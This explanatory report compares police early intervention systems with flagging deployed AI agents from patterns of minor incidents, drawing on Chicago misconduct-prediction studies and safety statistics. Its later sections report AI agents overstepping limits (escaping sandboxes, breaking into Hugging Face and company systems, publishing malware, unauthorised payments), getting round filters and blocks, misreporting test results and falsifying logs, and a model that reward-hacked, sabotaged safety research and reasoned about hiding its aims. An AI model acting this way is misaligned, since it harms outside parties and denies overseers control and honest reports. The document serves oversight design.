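# Flagging deployed AI agents for closer oversight from patterns of minor incidents

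## How police early intervention systems work, and how AI agents compare

An early intervention system (EIS), which many police departments call an early warning system, is a set of records and procedures for identifying officers who may be at risk of serious misconduct and helping them before it occurs. It flags worrying patterns of warning signs in each officer's record. Most of these signs are small or ambiguous, such as a citizen's complaint, a report that the officer used force, or a damaged patrol car.

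An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks over many steps by using tools such as code, browsers or email. Agents make small mistakes, and the organisations that run them have to decide when a series of mistakes calls for closer review, tighter limits or suspension. Police departments have been making similar decisions about their officers for about four decades.

### One officer, three complaints

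*Police Early Intervention Systems* (Worden, McLean and colleagues, 2018) divides an early intervention system (EIS) into four parts: performance indicators, a procedure for identifying officers, an intervention, and monitoring afterwards. An invented case shows how they fit together. In February, a driver complains that a patrol officer was rude during a traffic stop. In June, a man she arrested complains that she shoved him against a car. In October, a shopkeeper complains that she twisted his arm during an argument. She denies all the allegations, no witness can settle any of them, and the department files the three complaints as unproven.

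The complaints are indicators, which are events that the system counts. *Early Warning Systems* (Walker, Alpert and Kenney, 2001), the first in-depth investigation of the subject, found that a few departments counted only complaints. Most also counted other indicators, such as use-of-force reports, firearm discharges, lawsuits and high-speed pursuits.

The system identifies the officer in October, when she receives her third complaint in twelve months. That meets the threshold for a flag, which signals that somebody must look at her record. Walker and colleagues found that, among the systems that used complaints, 67 percent required three within a set period, and 76 percent set the period at 12 months. In a number of agencies, a supervisor or a board then carries out a second-stage review to judge whether the flag shows a real problem. Her sergeant might point out that she works nights on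 the busiest beat in the city, so her exposure, meaning her opportunity to draw complaints, is far above average. Or the sergeant might notice that all three encounters began with a quarrel she could have let drop.

If the sergeant settles on the quarrels, the intervention will probably start with a conversation, since 62 percent of the systems in the survey began with a review by the immediate supervisor. Nearly half used training classes for groups of flagged officers. New Orleans ran a four-day class on stress, conflict and how to avoid complaints. Supervisors there then had to monitor each flagged officer for six months and sign an evaluation every two weeks.

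Specialists disagree about whether a flag is a prediction. Samuel Walker has argued that an early intervention system is not meant to predict anything and only indicates that an officer's current performance needs to improve. Worden and colleagues reply that a department that intervenes must expect the trouble to continue if it does nothing. Their reply is hard to rebut, because without that expectation the department would have little reason to take up a sergeant's time. If a flag is a prediction, it is fair to ask how often it is correct.

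### From 44 officers to a national practice

The idea of police early intervention systems predates the scandal that made it famous. In the 1970s the police scholar Herman Goldstein observed that supervisors and colleagues knew who the problem officers were but did little about them. Several departments built warning systems that decade, but none seems to have lasted. In 1981 the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights recommended that every police department create one.

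In March 1991, a bystander filmed Los Angeles police officers beating a motorist, Rodney King. The Independent Commission on the Los Angeles Police Department, usually called the Christopher Commission, reported later that year. Its staff sorted the department's computer records by officer. About 1,800 officers faced at least one allegation of excessive force or improper tactics between 1986 and 1990. More than 1,400 of them had only one or two, but 44 had six or more, and one had 16. Those 44 also took part in an average of 13 uses of force each over about four years, compared with 4.2 for all officers who appeared in the force reports.

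The performance evaluations in the 44 officers' personnel files were generally very positive and often left out even complaints the department had upheld. One officer drew six complaints of excessive force or improper tactics in late 1986 and 1987, and the department upheld charges in two of them. His evaluation from the spring of 1987 praised "a truly caring attitude". Many supervisors did not know they could look up an officer's complaints, force reports and shootings in a database.

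The 44 officers became the best-known "problem officers" in American policing, though the Commission had set the threshold at six allegations for "illustration, not definition". It also conceded that a high count does not establish misconduct, since active officers in high-crime areas will properly use force more often. But it thought assignments and arrest rates alone could not explain such an extreme concentration of allegations. The Commission compiled its list afterwards, for one department. The list is strong evidence that managers ignored information they already held, but it does not show how many beatings a flag would have prevented.

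By the end of the decade the idea had spread. In 1998 and 1999, Walker and colleagues surveyed 832 police and sheriffs' departments serving at least 50,000 people and got usable answers from 571. About 27 percent had a system and another 12 percent were planning one. Half of the existing systems dated from 1994 or later. Walker and colleagues warned that some departments may have claimed a system that did not really function, so the share with a system may be too high.

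Federal pressure also did much to spread EIS. When the Justice Department finds a pattern of unlawful policing, it can negotiate a consent decree, a reform agreement that a court enforces. The decree that followed its first such investigation, in Pittsburgh in 1997, required an EIS, and the requirement became routine. The U.S. Department of Justice's *An Interactive Guide to the Civil Rights Division's Police Reforms* (2017) lists 21 agreements with EIS provisions, from Pittsburgh to Baltimore. By 2016, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Early Intervention Systems* (2021), about 69 percent of local police departments with 100 or more officers had an EIS, as did about 80 percent of those with 500 or more. Among all law enforcement agencies, the share was only 12.4 percent. Federal pressure has since eased. In May 2025, the Justice Department moved to drop its lawsuits against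 the Louisville and Minneapolis police, along with the proposed decrees.

### Why unproven complaints count

In a 2017 account of its police reform work, the U.S. Department of Justice said an EIS is meant to give officers early help from management, such as training or counselling, and expressly not to punish them. Much of the design depends on the system being non-punitive.

The Los Angeles police sorted complaints into four outcomes. "Sustained" meant that the officer was guilty, "unfounded" that the event never happened, "exonerated" that it happened but was justified, and "not sustained" that the evidence conflicted too much to tell. Often the only evidence was the officer's word against the citizen's. Over the five years that the Commission studied, the department sustained 2.0 percent of the public's allegations of excessive force, so an early intervention system that counted only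 sustained complaints would have had very little data.

A sergeant can talk to an officer without the proof that discipline requires, because a mistaken flag takes only an hour of the officer's time and causes some embarrassment. Part of the rationale for early intervention, according to Worden and colleagues, is that poor performance often takes forms that discipline cannot reach, such as an unsustained complaint or a use of force that stayed within policy. Later data support counting unsustained complaints. The University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Understanding and Improving Early Intervention Systems* found that an officer's entire record of complaints was significantly more predictive than the sustained ones alone. Los Angeles had used a stricter test, even though its police department rarely sustained complaints. The Los Angeles Times' *LAPD Reports Monitoring 60 Officers for Use of Force*,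 from 1994, described a watch list on which every officer had at least two sustained complaints related to excessive force.

Help and punishment are harder to separate in practice. Walker and colleagues describe the basic strategy as education and deterrence, and deterrence works only on officers who fear a penalty. Officers selected by the system may also face informal stigma. Russek and Fitzpatrick (2021), in *Early Intervention Systems*, write that Chicago abandoned an early tool after two years, reportedly because officers felt it targeted them unfairly. Weak evidence is tolerable while the response stays mild, but officers can reasonably demand proof if they start losing promotions because of a flag.

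### Agents, deployments and minor incidents

For AI agents, the incident record belongs to a deployment, which is one agent set up for one purpose, with a given model version, instructions, tools and permissions. If an insurance company uses the same model to sort incoming claims and to maintain its website, those are two deployments.

A minor incident is a recorded fault or rule breach that did little or no harm by itself. Three invented examples:

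- The website agent has permission to edit one folder. It changes a settings file in another folder because that makes the task easier.
- A filter blocks the claims agent from an outside site, so it fetches the same page through a translation service.
- An agent reports that all its tests passed, when it had skipped two that kept failing.

Nobody is hurt in these minor incidents, and the work may even be good in each case. A serious failure is an event harmful enough that the monitoring exists to prevent it, such as the agent deleting the claims database or emailing medical records to strangers.

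None of the three examples would justify more than a correction on its own. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested an eight-criterion framework for escalating AI incidents on ten real and constructed cases. They concluded that assessing incidents only one at a time misses harm that emerges as they accumulate. An EIS rests on the further, more contestable idea that small events which have done almost no harm predict a large one.

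### How to score a flag

A few statistical terms help in judging such a forecast. Russek and Fitzpatrick imagine 100 officers, ten of whom will go on to have an adverse event. That share, 10 percent, is the base rate. Picking ten officers at random would catch one of the ten on average, while a perfect rule would catch them all. Real rules fall somewhere between. The table below uses invented numbers for a rule that flags 20 of 100 monitored units. A monitored unit is whatever the incidents are attributed to, such as an officer or a deployment.

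| | Serious failure would follow | No serious failure would follow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The 14 flagged units that would have been fine are false positives, and the four failing units that the rule didn't flag are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged units that go on to fail, here 6 of 20, or 30 percent. Recall is the share of failing units that were flagged, here 6 of 10, or 60 percent. Although most of its flags are false positives, the rule finds three times as many failing units as random selection, which would find only two among 20 units on average. Whether the rule is worth using depends on the burden of each flag and the harm from each failure.

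The column headings use "would follow" because an intervention can change what happens. If a department counsels a flagged officer and nothing bad happens, it cannot tell whether the counselling worked or the flag was a false positive, so nobody can fill in the top row simply by watching what happens after an intervention.

### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

Little published research compares police officers with AI agents directly, so the case for borrowing from the police has to rest on argument. The two are similar mostly in the work they do. Both use discretion in situations that no rulebook fully covers, as when a patrol officer decides whether to search a car or an agent decides which command to run. Both perform many small acts, nearly all of them unremarkable. Both also work largely unobserved. A citizen sees one encounter, a sergeant sees a fraction of a shift, and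 an agent's user often sees only the finished result.

AI agents leave much fuller records than police officers do. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that many failures that are hard to see in an agent's final output are visible in its trajectory, the step-by-step record of what it did. In policing, a complaint exists only if somebody files it, and the Christopher Commission had evidence that officers did not always report their use of force. But agent logs can also be incomplete or false. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an incident that year in which about a tenth of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and the agents had learned to falsify the record of their own tool use.

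A bigger difference is that many AI agents can be copies of the same model. One officer's complaints reveal little about other officers, but a thousand deployments may run on one model version and share any flaw it has. Evidence of a flaw can therefore accumulate in days, and a fault in one deployment may be a reason to check all of them. The fault may also come from that deployment's own instructions or permissions, in which case it is not evidence against the others.

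Russek and Fitzpatrick observe that an officer's risk becomes easier to predict over the course of a career, as the department collects more records. An AI agent may never accumulate a comparable record, because its operator can replace the model overnight, leaving a deployment that has the same name and duties but behaves differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) therefore recommends recalibrating monitoring thresholds after major system changes as well as on a regular schedule.

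An agent also has no reputation, pension or promotion to protect. Much of the caution in police systems is meant to protect the officer. Suspending an agent on thin evidence does it no comparable wrong, so operators would seem free to respond much more sternly to unproven faults. But a mistaken suspension still harms the people who rely on the agent's work and the team that built it. Those people do have careers, and if every recorded fault counts against them, they will have the same reasons as any police precinct to record fewer.

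## Whether minor incidents predict serious ones among people and workplaces

*Predicting Police Misconduct* (Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig, 2024) is one of the most thorough tests of whether small events predict larger ones. It uses records the three researchers obtained while helping Chicago's police department build an EIS. The dataset holds 113,768 officer-years, each describing one officer at the end of a year between 2010 and 2018. Each entry includes counts of complaints, uses of force and arrests over as much as five years, along with attendance, assignment and experience. The researchers checked whether each officer committed misconduct in the following two years.

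On-duty misconduct meant a complaint that investigators sustained, for instance about excessive force, an improper search or verbal abuse. Off-duty misconduct meant any complaint, sustained or not, about matters such as domestic incidents, drugs or alcohol. The base rates were 1.9 percent on duty and 4.8 percent off duty.

These outcomes are only rough proxies for the disasters that an EIS is meant to prevent. A sustained complaint of verbal abuse is much less serious than an unjustified shooting, and *Problem Officers and Problem Behavior* (2025) questions whether a single "adverse event" corresponds to problem behaviour. Stoddard and colleagues got similar results, though, when they counted only sustained complaints of excessive force.

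### What the Chicago model could predict

The model was a set of decision trees, built one after another so that each new tree corrected the errors of the earlier ones. To test it, Stoddard and colleagues split the officers at random into three groups and scored each group with a model trained on the other two, so no officer was scored by a model trained on his own history.

The Chicago model's accuracy was measured by its AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that it gives a randomly chosen officer who went on to commit misconduct a higher score than a randomly chosen officer who did not. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. The Chicago model's AUC was 0.752 for on-duty misconduct and 0.682 for off-duty misconduct. Tools that forecast whether a criminal defendant will skip court or be arrested again have AUCs between 0.65 and 0.73.

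Of the 1 percent of officers with the highest on-duty scores, about 120 people each year, 12.3 percent committed on-duty misconduct within two years. That is 6.7 times the average rate, although about seven in eight of these officers committed no on-duty misconduct in that period.

A model with a respectable AUC can still produce many false positives when the outcome it predicts is rare. In a force of 12,500, a base rate of 1.9 percent means that about 238 officers will commit on-duty misconduct in the next two years. Flagging the top 5 percent selects 625 officers. Recall at that threshold was about 22 percent, so the flagged group includes 53 of the 238 and misses 185. The other 572 flags are false positives, which makes precision about 8 percent. Selecting 625 officers at random would have identified only about 12 of the 238, so the model does more than four times better than chance.

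### Many small complaints or one grave one

The most useful result for anyone designing a monitoring system is that an accumulation of complaints, many of them minor, was a better warning than a complaint that investigators had proved. Stoddard and colleagues compared two simple rules. One flagged every officer with a sustained complaint in the past five years, about 7 percent of the force. The other flagged the same number of officers, choosing those with the most complaints of any kind, proven or not. About 3 percent of the officers flagged by the first rule later had a sustained complaint, compared with 5 percent of those flagged by the second.

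In New York data, too, officers with the most past lawsuits were more likely to have an expensive lawsuit later than officers who had already had an expensive one.

Excluding complaints that were not sustained made predictions much worse. A model that used only complaint records and flagged 5 percent of officers had a recall of 16.1 percent for on-duty misconduct. With only sustained complaints, recall fell to 8.6 percent, compared with 5 percent for flagging officers at random. The likely reason is that sustained complaints were scarce, as in Los Angeles. Chicago sustained only 3.1 percent of on-duty complaints.

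Adding detail about each complaint improved recall only slightly. A model with 30 simple counts reached a recall of 21 percent, and one with 800 more detailed variables reached 22.2 percent. Even ranking officers by their number of complaints over two years, without a model, reached 16.4 percent.

Busy officers attract more complaints, but this exposure explains only part of why complaint counts predict misconduct. Stoddard and colleagues estimated the risk they would expect from each officer's assignment and activity, such as arrests and street stops, then ranked officers again by the remaining risk. Assignment and activity explained 41 percent of the variation in on-duty risk scores, but 72 percent of the officers flagged by the original model were still flagged after the adjustment. Where the two rankings disagreed, the original was more accurate: 10 percent of the officers flagged only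 by the original went on to commit misconduct, compared with 6.3 percent of those flagged only by the adjusted version.

### From complaints to lawsuits

Sustained complaints come from the same complaints system as the predictors, so lawsuits are a more independent outcome, and usually a more serious one. Rozema and Schanzenbach (2018), in *Good Cop, Bad Cop*, used civilian allegations against Chicago officers from 2002 to 2008 to predict civil rights lawsuits from 2009 to 2014. These suits are hard to win, so lawyers who are paid a share of the damages have little reason to bring trivial ones. Lawyers also could not have used complaint histories to choose whom to sue, because those records were not public until late 2015.

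Rozema and Schanzenbach first worked out how many allegations an officer had received beyond what they would expect for his district, period, age and experience. They then reduced this excess according to how far it could be trusted:

estimated propensity = average excess × reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation that reflects lasting differences between officers rather than luck. If an officer's excess is two allegations and the reliability is 0.4, the estimate of the officer's lasting excess is 2 × 0.4, or 0.8. This adjustment, called shrinkage, keeps one bad year from counting too heavily against an officer.

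For the 80 percent of officers with the lowest estimates, allegations had no relationship to later lawsuits, and an officer with a moderate number of allegations was no more likely to face a serious lawsuit than one with none. The risk rose steeply near the top. Officers in the worst 1 percent generated almost five times the payouts and over four times the damages of a typical officer. This strongly supports watching for extreme accumulations of allegations, but it is also a reason not to treat every additional complaint as a step towards disaster.

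Chicago dropped about 55 percent of investigations because the complainant would not sign an affidavit, a sworn statement that carries a penalty for lying. These unsworn allegations predicted lawsuits just as well as sworn ones, which suggests that the requirement did not mainly screen out false accusations.

Before Jason Van Dyke shot and killed 17-year-old Laquan McDonald in 2014, the allegations against him put him in the worst 3 percent of the department's officers. That group included about 360 of roughly 12,000 officers, and the department could not have known from the allegations alone which of them would kill somebody. Still, as Schanzenbach suggested in the American Economic Association's *Good cop, bad cop* (2019), the night might have gone differently if the department had flagged Van Dyke and given him a partner.

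### How little the worst few account for

Rozema and Schanzenbach estimated that replacing the worst 1 percent of officers, about 120 people, with average ones would have saved Chicago over $6 million in payouts between 2009 and 2014. The city paid nearly $50 million a year, about $300 million over the six years, so the saving would have been roughly 2 percent of that total.

Chalfin and Kaplan (2020), in *How Many Complaints Against Police Officers Can Be Abated*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They followed Chicago officers who joined between 2000 and 2007, ranked them by complaints during their 18-month probation, and simulated replacing the worst 10 percent with officers from the middle of the ranking. According to the American Society of Criminology's *Removing 'bad apples' from police forces* (2021), a summary of the published version, this would have cut force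 complaints over the next ten years by 6.1 percent and all complaints by 4.6 percent. Chicago was dismissing about 0.2 percent of its officers a year, so even this modest reduction would have required dismissing officers on a scale the city had never attempted.

The gain is small partly because the replacements also draw complaints. Officers at the 90th percentile for force complaints in probation drew 2.76 complaints each over the following decade, compared with 1.67 for median officers. Ranking officers on five years of records raised the reduction in force complaints to 16 percent, but by then the officers had spent five years on the street and were harder to dismiss.

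The Chicago prediction study found the same limit. The study's policy brief for the University of Chicago Crime Lab reports that the riskiest 2 percent of officers accounted for 10 percent of on-duty misconduct, and that most misconduct involved officers the system would not have flagged. A large group at ordinary risk can produce more cases than a small group at high risk, which epidemiologists call the prevention paradox.

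Flagging can still be useful. Chalfin and Kaplan simulated only the removal of officers, and they acknowledge that a system that also deterred the rest of the force could achieve more. But a department won't eliminate most misconduct by dealing with its worst few officers.

### Why the names on the list keep changing

Worden and colleagues describe an analysis of one large police agency in which a small number of officers accounted for a large share of complaints and other indicators each year, but they were mostly different officers each time. An officer whose record looked like a problem at one point tended not to have such a record later. If some officers really were more prone to trouble, the same ones should have had the most complaints and other indicators every year.

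Chance explains a good deal of the concentration of complaints among a few police officers. Chalfin and Kaplan counted 2,566 use-of-force complaints against 11,283 Chicago officers over five years, and the top 2 percent of officers accounted for 26.2 percent of them. Complaints can be concentrated even if all officers behave identically. If a city of 1,000 officers receives five complaints, each about a different officer, half a percent of the force accounts for every complaint.

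To see how much of Chicago's concentration came from this effect, Chalfin and Kaplan assigned the complaints to officers at random. The 2 percent of officers with the most complaints then had 18.3 percent of them. At an average of 0.23 complaints per officer, about 250 officers, or slightly over 2 percent of the force, would have two or more by chance. But almost no one would have six, the number that the Christopher Commission used to pick out its 44 officers in Los Angeles, so chance is a poor explanation for very high counts.

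A changing list and a real difference between officers can easily go together. Imagine 1,000 officers on identical beats. Nine hundred of them draw 0.3 complaints a year on average, and 100 troublesome ones draw 1.2, with luck deciding the actual number each year. (The figures below use the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events.)

In any one year about 15 officers will draw three or more complaints, 12 of them troublesome and three ordinary. The next year those 15 will average about one complaint each, compared with 0.39 for the whole force, so the list predicts future complaints quite well. It does not predict who will make the next list, because only one or two of the 15 will reach three complaints again. A manager who compared the two lists would find almost entirely different names and might wrongly decide that the counts were worthless.

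Chicago's records show a similar pattern. Among officers in the top 2 percent for force complaints during probation, 17.7 percent were also in the top 2 percent over the next ten years. That is about nine times the share expected by chance, but more than four-fifths still dropped out of the top group. The same drift back towards the average can make an ineffective intervention look effective, because officers flagged after an unusually bad year tend to improve anyway.

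### Heinrich's triangle

The theory that minor incidents warn of serious ones was applied in factories long before it was applied in police departments. Herbert Heinrich studied industrial accident records from insurance companies and derived a ratio that safety managers still quote: for every major injury, there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. *Sand casting safety assessment for foundry enterprises* reports that the ratio came from 550,000 accidents, of which 1,666 caused death or major injury, 48,334 caused minor injury, and 500,000 caused no injury. When the ratio is drawn as a triangle, major injuries are at the tip and accidents without injury are at the base.

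The ratio describes a very large number of accidents. Managers usually infer from it that reducing minor accidents will also reduce serious ones, which follows only if both have the same causes. *A chemical accident cause text mining method based on improved accident triangle* states this assumption, describing the triangle as a sign that similar risk factors lie behind serious and minor accidents. The ratio cannot establish it. For example, a warehouse might prevent most of its back strains by buying better trolleys but leave the faulty brakes on its forklift trucks unrepaired. Its minor injuries would fall sharply while the risk of a death stayed the same.

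The foundry study found one sand casting explosion in China since 2001 and used Heinrich's ratio to conclude that 29 minor-injury accidents and 300 harmless ones had also happened. Nobody had counted those 329 accidents. They may have happened, but a ratio from old insurance files covering many kinds of accidents is not evidence that they did.

Researchers remain divided about Heinrich's theory. *Detection of Common Causes between Air Traffic Serious and Major Incidents* mentions critics who blame accidents mainly on poor management systems, and a statistical study of workplace accidents that aimed to confirm the theory. Heinrich's triangle is still widely used, with versions for railways, construction and chemical plants.

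### Do injury rates track deaths?

American companies have for decades judged their safety by the total recordable incident rate, or TRIR. A recordable incident is a work-related injury or illness that, for example, needs treatment beyond first aid or keeps the worker off the job. The rate is

TRIR = recordable incidents × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

where 200,000 hours is about a year's work for 100 people. If Heinrich's theory held for injuries in general, companies with a high rate should also have more deaths.

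In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) worked with leaders of ten construction companies to test whether the total recordable incident rate (TRIR) is associated with deaths. Using 17 years of incident data, they found no discernible association and concluded that recordable injuries occur almost entirely at random. The trade magazine ENR wrote that the study seemed to overturn a "cherished safety theory".

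Hallowell and colleagues report over 3 trillion worker-hours of data, which seems too high. Over 17 years, that would be the work of about 88 million full-time employees, far more than ten construction companies employ. If the figure is wrong, it is hard to judge how much statistical power the test against deaths had, but this would not affect their argument about the precision of the rate, which rests on ordinary statistics.

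That argument begins with a company that records one injury in 200,000 hours. Its TRIR is 1.00, but the 95 percent confidence interval, the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with that record, runs from 0.18 to 5.66. If the company records two injuries in the next 200,000 hours, its rate doubles and a manager may well demand an explanation, but the two periods are statistically indistinguishable. The company would need about 300 million hours of work, or 150,000 people working for a year, to report a rate of 1.0 accurate to within 0.05.

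This makes the missing link with deaths harder to interpret. Injuries and deaths may have different causes, but an injury rate that is mostly noise would fail to track deaths even if the causes were the same. The study is good evidence against using a company's overall injury rate to warn of fatal accidents, but weaker evidence against the idea that particular kinds of minor accident precede particular kinds of disaster.

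### When small events carry a warning

Chicago's complaints predicted worse misconduct, but the builders' injury rates did not predict deaths. The most plausible explanation is that the complaints had more of a common cause. The same bad temper may lead a police officer to insult one driver, shove another and seriously injure a third, depending partly on who the driver is.

Several findings suggest that an officer's record partly reflects lasting traits of the officer. Rozema and Schanzenbach looked at 780 cases in which officers moved into a new district. For every extra allegation, relative to their new colleagues, that their records elsewhere predicted, these officers drew 0.98 extra allegations after the move. The 1 percent of officers with the worst civilian allegations also drew about twice the average number of internal complaints, many of them for neglecting their duties, and four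 times the average for off-duty behaviour such as drunk driving, which a high number of arrests would not explain.

An injury rate gives a cut finger that needs four stitches the same weight as a death, and it leaves out near misses that could have killed somebody, such as a hammer that falls from a scaffold and lands a metre from a worker. The cut finger could not have been fatal even with worse luck. A practical test for any minor incident is whether the same fault could have caused the serious failure in less fortunate circumstances. If it could not, such incidents may still be worth fixing, but even a large number of them is weak evidence of serious danger.

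This also helps to explain why fine detail added so little in Chicago. Complaints about on-duty conduct already concern one kind of activity, an officer's dealings with the public, so a simple count combines events that plausibly belong together, unlike a total of cut fingers, back strains and falling hammers. The Chicago result is therefore weak support for counting everything in one total. Stoddard and colleagues also found it important to separate broad categories, such as on-duty and off-duty complaints.

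Even incidents with a common cause are uninformative when there are too few of them. In the imaginary force of 1,000, a rule of three complaints in one year found only 12 of the 100 troublesome officers. Over five years, a rule of five complaints would find about 71 of them, along with 17 ordinary officers. Random variation in the counts is more likely to cancel out over a longer period, so real differences between officers become easier to see. Worden and colleagues criticise police systems for looking back only a year, or even three months, for much the same reason. However, a troublesome officer keeps working while the evidence builds up.

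The counts also have to be accurate. Cooper's *Safety Metrics* discusses complaints that companies use injury rates to assign blame and reward managers, that the rates are easy to manipulate, and that injuries are under-reported. A falling count alone doesn't show whether the workplace is safer or people have stopped reporting.

Data from the Chicago police allow a rare measurement of how much poor records weaken predictions of misconduct. From 2017, investigators began to sustain a much larger share of on-duty complaints, after the department had started issuing body cameras and while the city was overhauling its complaints agency. Total complaints and uses of force were falling at the time, so Stoddard and colleagues concluded that investigators were catching more of the misconduct that occurred. They trained one model on the older records and another on the newer ones, then used both to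 score the officers of 2017. The 66 officers whom both models flagged had the highest rate of later misconduct, 27.3 percent, so even the older records were useful for prediction. But the model trained on those records missed 181 officers whom the newer model flagged, and 22.1 percent of them later committed misconduct, compared with an average of 2.9 percent for the force.

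## Whether small faults in AI agents precede serious ones

Minor incidents are a warning of serious failures when both have the same cause. For an AI agent, the most likely common cause is a habit the model learned in training. For example, the invented agent that skipped two failing tests and reported that every test had passed may have learned to get a good score by any route it could find. The same habit might lead it to steal an answer from another company's computers. Writing dates in the wrong format is also a fault, but it is unlikely to share a cause with data theft.

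In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, published detailed accounts of agents that did serious damage. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own training and testing, where they often run models without the safeguards that customers get.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack computer systems. The agents were supposed to stay inside isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, largely to find answers to their test.

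Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also broke into OpenAI's research systems and could read 956 stored secrets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) puts the number of agents involved at about 1,200. This was a serious failure, although OpenAI's customers lost no data.

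Smaller signs had been accumulating for two months:

- **12 May:** An agent in training left a note in a shared software store, asking other agents for a missing file.
- **26 May:** An agent reached the internet from a sandbox that was meant to have no connection. Around this time an internal team noticed both the notes and the forbidden internet use.
- **26 June:** Agents gained administrator access to the software store.
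- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the agents' improvised message board, and on-call staff decided that the test could continue.
- **4 July:** Heavy agent activity knocked out the software store. OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted the tests within days.
- **8 July:** Agents set up a new message board and were on the internet again.
- **11 July:** Agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

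The note of 12 May harmed nobody, but the agent wrote it because it was stuck on a task and went outside its permitted tools for help. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were doing much the same. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI's agents began writing to a public wiki on 24 May, and that one of the wiki's moderators noticed in June and started deleting what the agents wrote. In a statement carried by Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had seen early signs of unintended internet use before July. It also said it had historically treated misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not want, as mainly a research question.

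This is the best single case for treating minor incidents as warnings, because the same behaviours recurred in increasingly serious forms. But it is only one case, and it became famous because it ended badly. Most of the account comes from OpenAI. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that the outside investigators worked on site for six days and could not question the model involved.

In its technical report, OpenAI calls the incident a rare and unexpected combination of impossible tasks, very persistent agents and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. This description is compatible with two months of warning signs. But if the individual factors are common and the combination is rare, most runs that show these factors will end harmlessly, and a rule that flags them will produce many false positives.

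### What OpenAI found in its old logs

After July, OpenAI went back through its records. In September it published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour, along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. By mid-October the list had grown to 19 incidents, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). They dated from January to 6 October, but most had happened in May or June.

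OpenAI rated two of the four newest cases "critical". In one, an agent got round a block on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data without permission. In the other, an agent looking up data for a dashboard accessed and changed live internal systems. In a third case, on 26 June, an agent made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet its testers had not given it. That agent ran on a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family, and GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face incident.

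These cases make the period before July look worse, but nobody could have used most of them as a warning at the time. OpenAI, for example, didn't learn of the wallet payment until September. A flagging rule running in June could not have counted such incidents, so its success would have depended on how quickly somebody reviewed the logs.

Reviewing logs after a disaster also makes small faults look more predictive than they are. OpenAI's investigators knew which behaviours to look for and improved their monitoring software to find them. Equally careful searches of models that never caused serious harm might turn up similar faults. OpenAI notes that reward hacking (scoring well by cheating the test) occurs in current leading models generally. If nearly every model cheats sometimes, knowing that one has cheated does little to distinguish it from the rest, though knowing how often or in what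 way it cheats might.

Case histories like these cover only agents that went on to fail seriously. They can show how many of those agents had given earlier signs, which is something like recall, but not precision, because they leave out agents that had the same small faults and no serious failure. The companies' accounts of these incidents therefore can't replace a direct test. Such a test would count each deployment's minor incidents over one period, then compare serious failures in the next period between deployments with high and low counts, as Stoddard and colleagues did with Chicago police officers.

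### Anthropic's serious cases and its minor ones

The same difficulty is clearer in Anthropic's record because of the order of discovery. The company published its serious incidents in July and September, then a set of milder ones in October.

The serious incidents all occurred in cybersecurity exercises. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic reports that it published malicious software in a public software library, that 15 outside systems installed it, and that the model then entered a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records.

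Anthropic blamed biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence to justify continuing, and recklessness in pursuit of the task. The company had described milder forms of both in its system cards, the documents it publishes with each new model. Claude Fable 5 had talked itself into price-fixing in a business exercise after earlier calling it unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials.

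There were small signs with a plausible common cause, and they indicated the kind of failure that followed but not its scale. Anthropic writes that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and that the incidents changed its view of how harmful known faults could be. The examples from the system cards also involved other Claude models, so counting incidents separately for each model would not have grouped them together.

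The October findings appear in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In these cases, Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, or got round the limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour significantly less severe than in the earlier incidents.

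Most of these would count as minor incidents, and several resemble the hypothetical claims agent that fetched a blocked page by another route. They support the view that minor and serious incidents share a cause, since an agent that works around a fee and an agent that breaks into a company both put the task ahead of a limit. They are weaker evidence that minor incidents come first, because Anthropic reported them after the serious cases, when it was searching its records much harder than before.

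### Whether a learned fault spreads

Experiments can avoid some of these problems, because researchers can teach a model a small fault and then look for worse ones. Anthropic did this in a November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The researchers gave a model at an early stage of training information about ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards high scores, to train it on coding exercises from Claude's development that they knew could be cheated.

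The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also did worse on tests of unrelated misconduct. When the researchers asked it to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried in 12 percent of attempts to sabotage the work in ways that would make cheating harder to detect. When they asked it simple questions, such as what its goals were, half of its answers involved reasoning about how to appear well-behaved while hiding other aims. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* emphasised that nobody had trained or instructed the model to do any of this.

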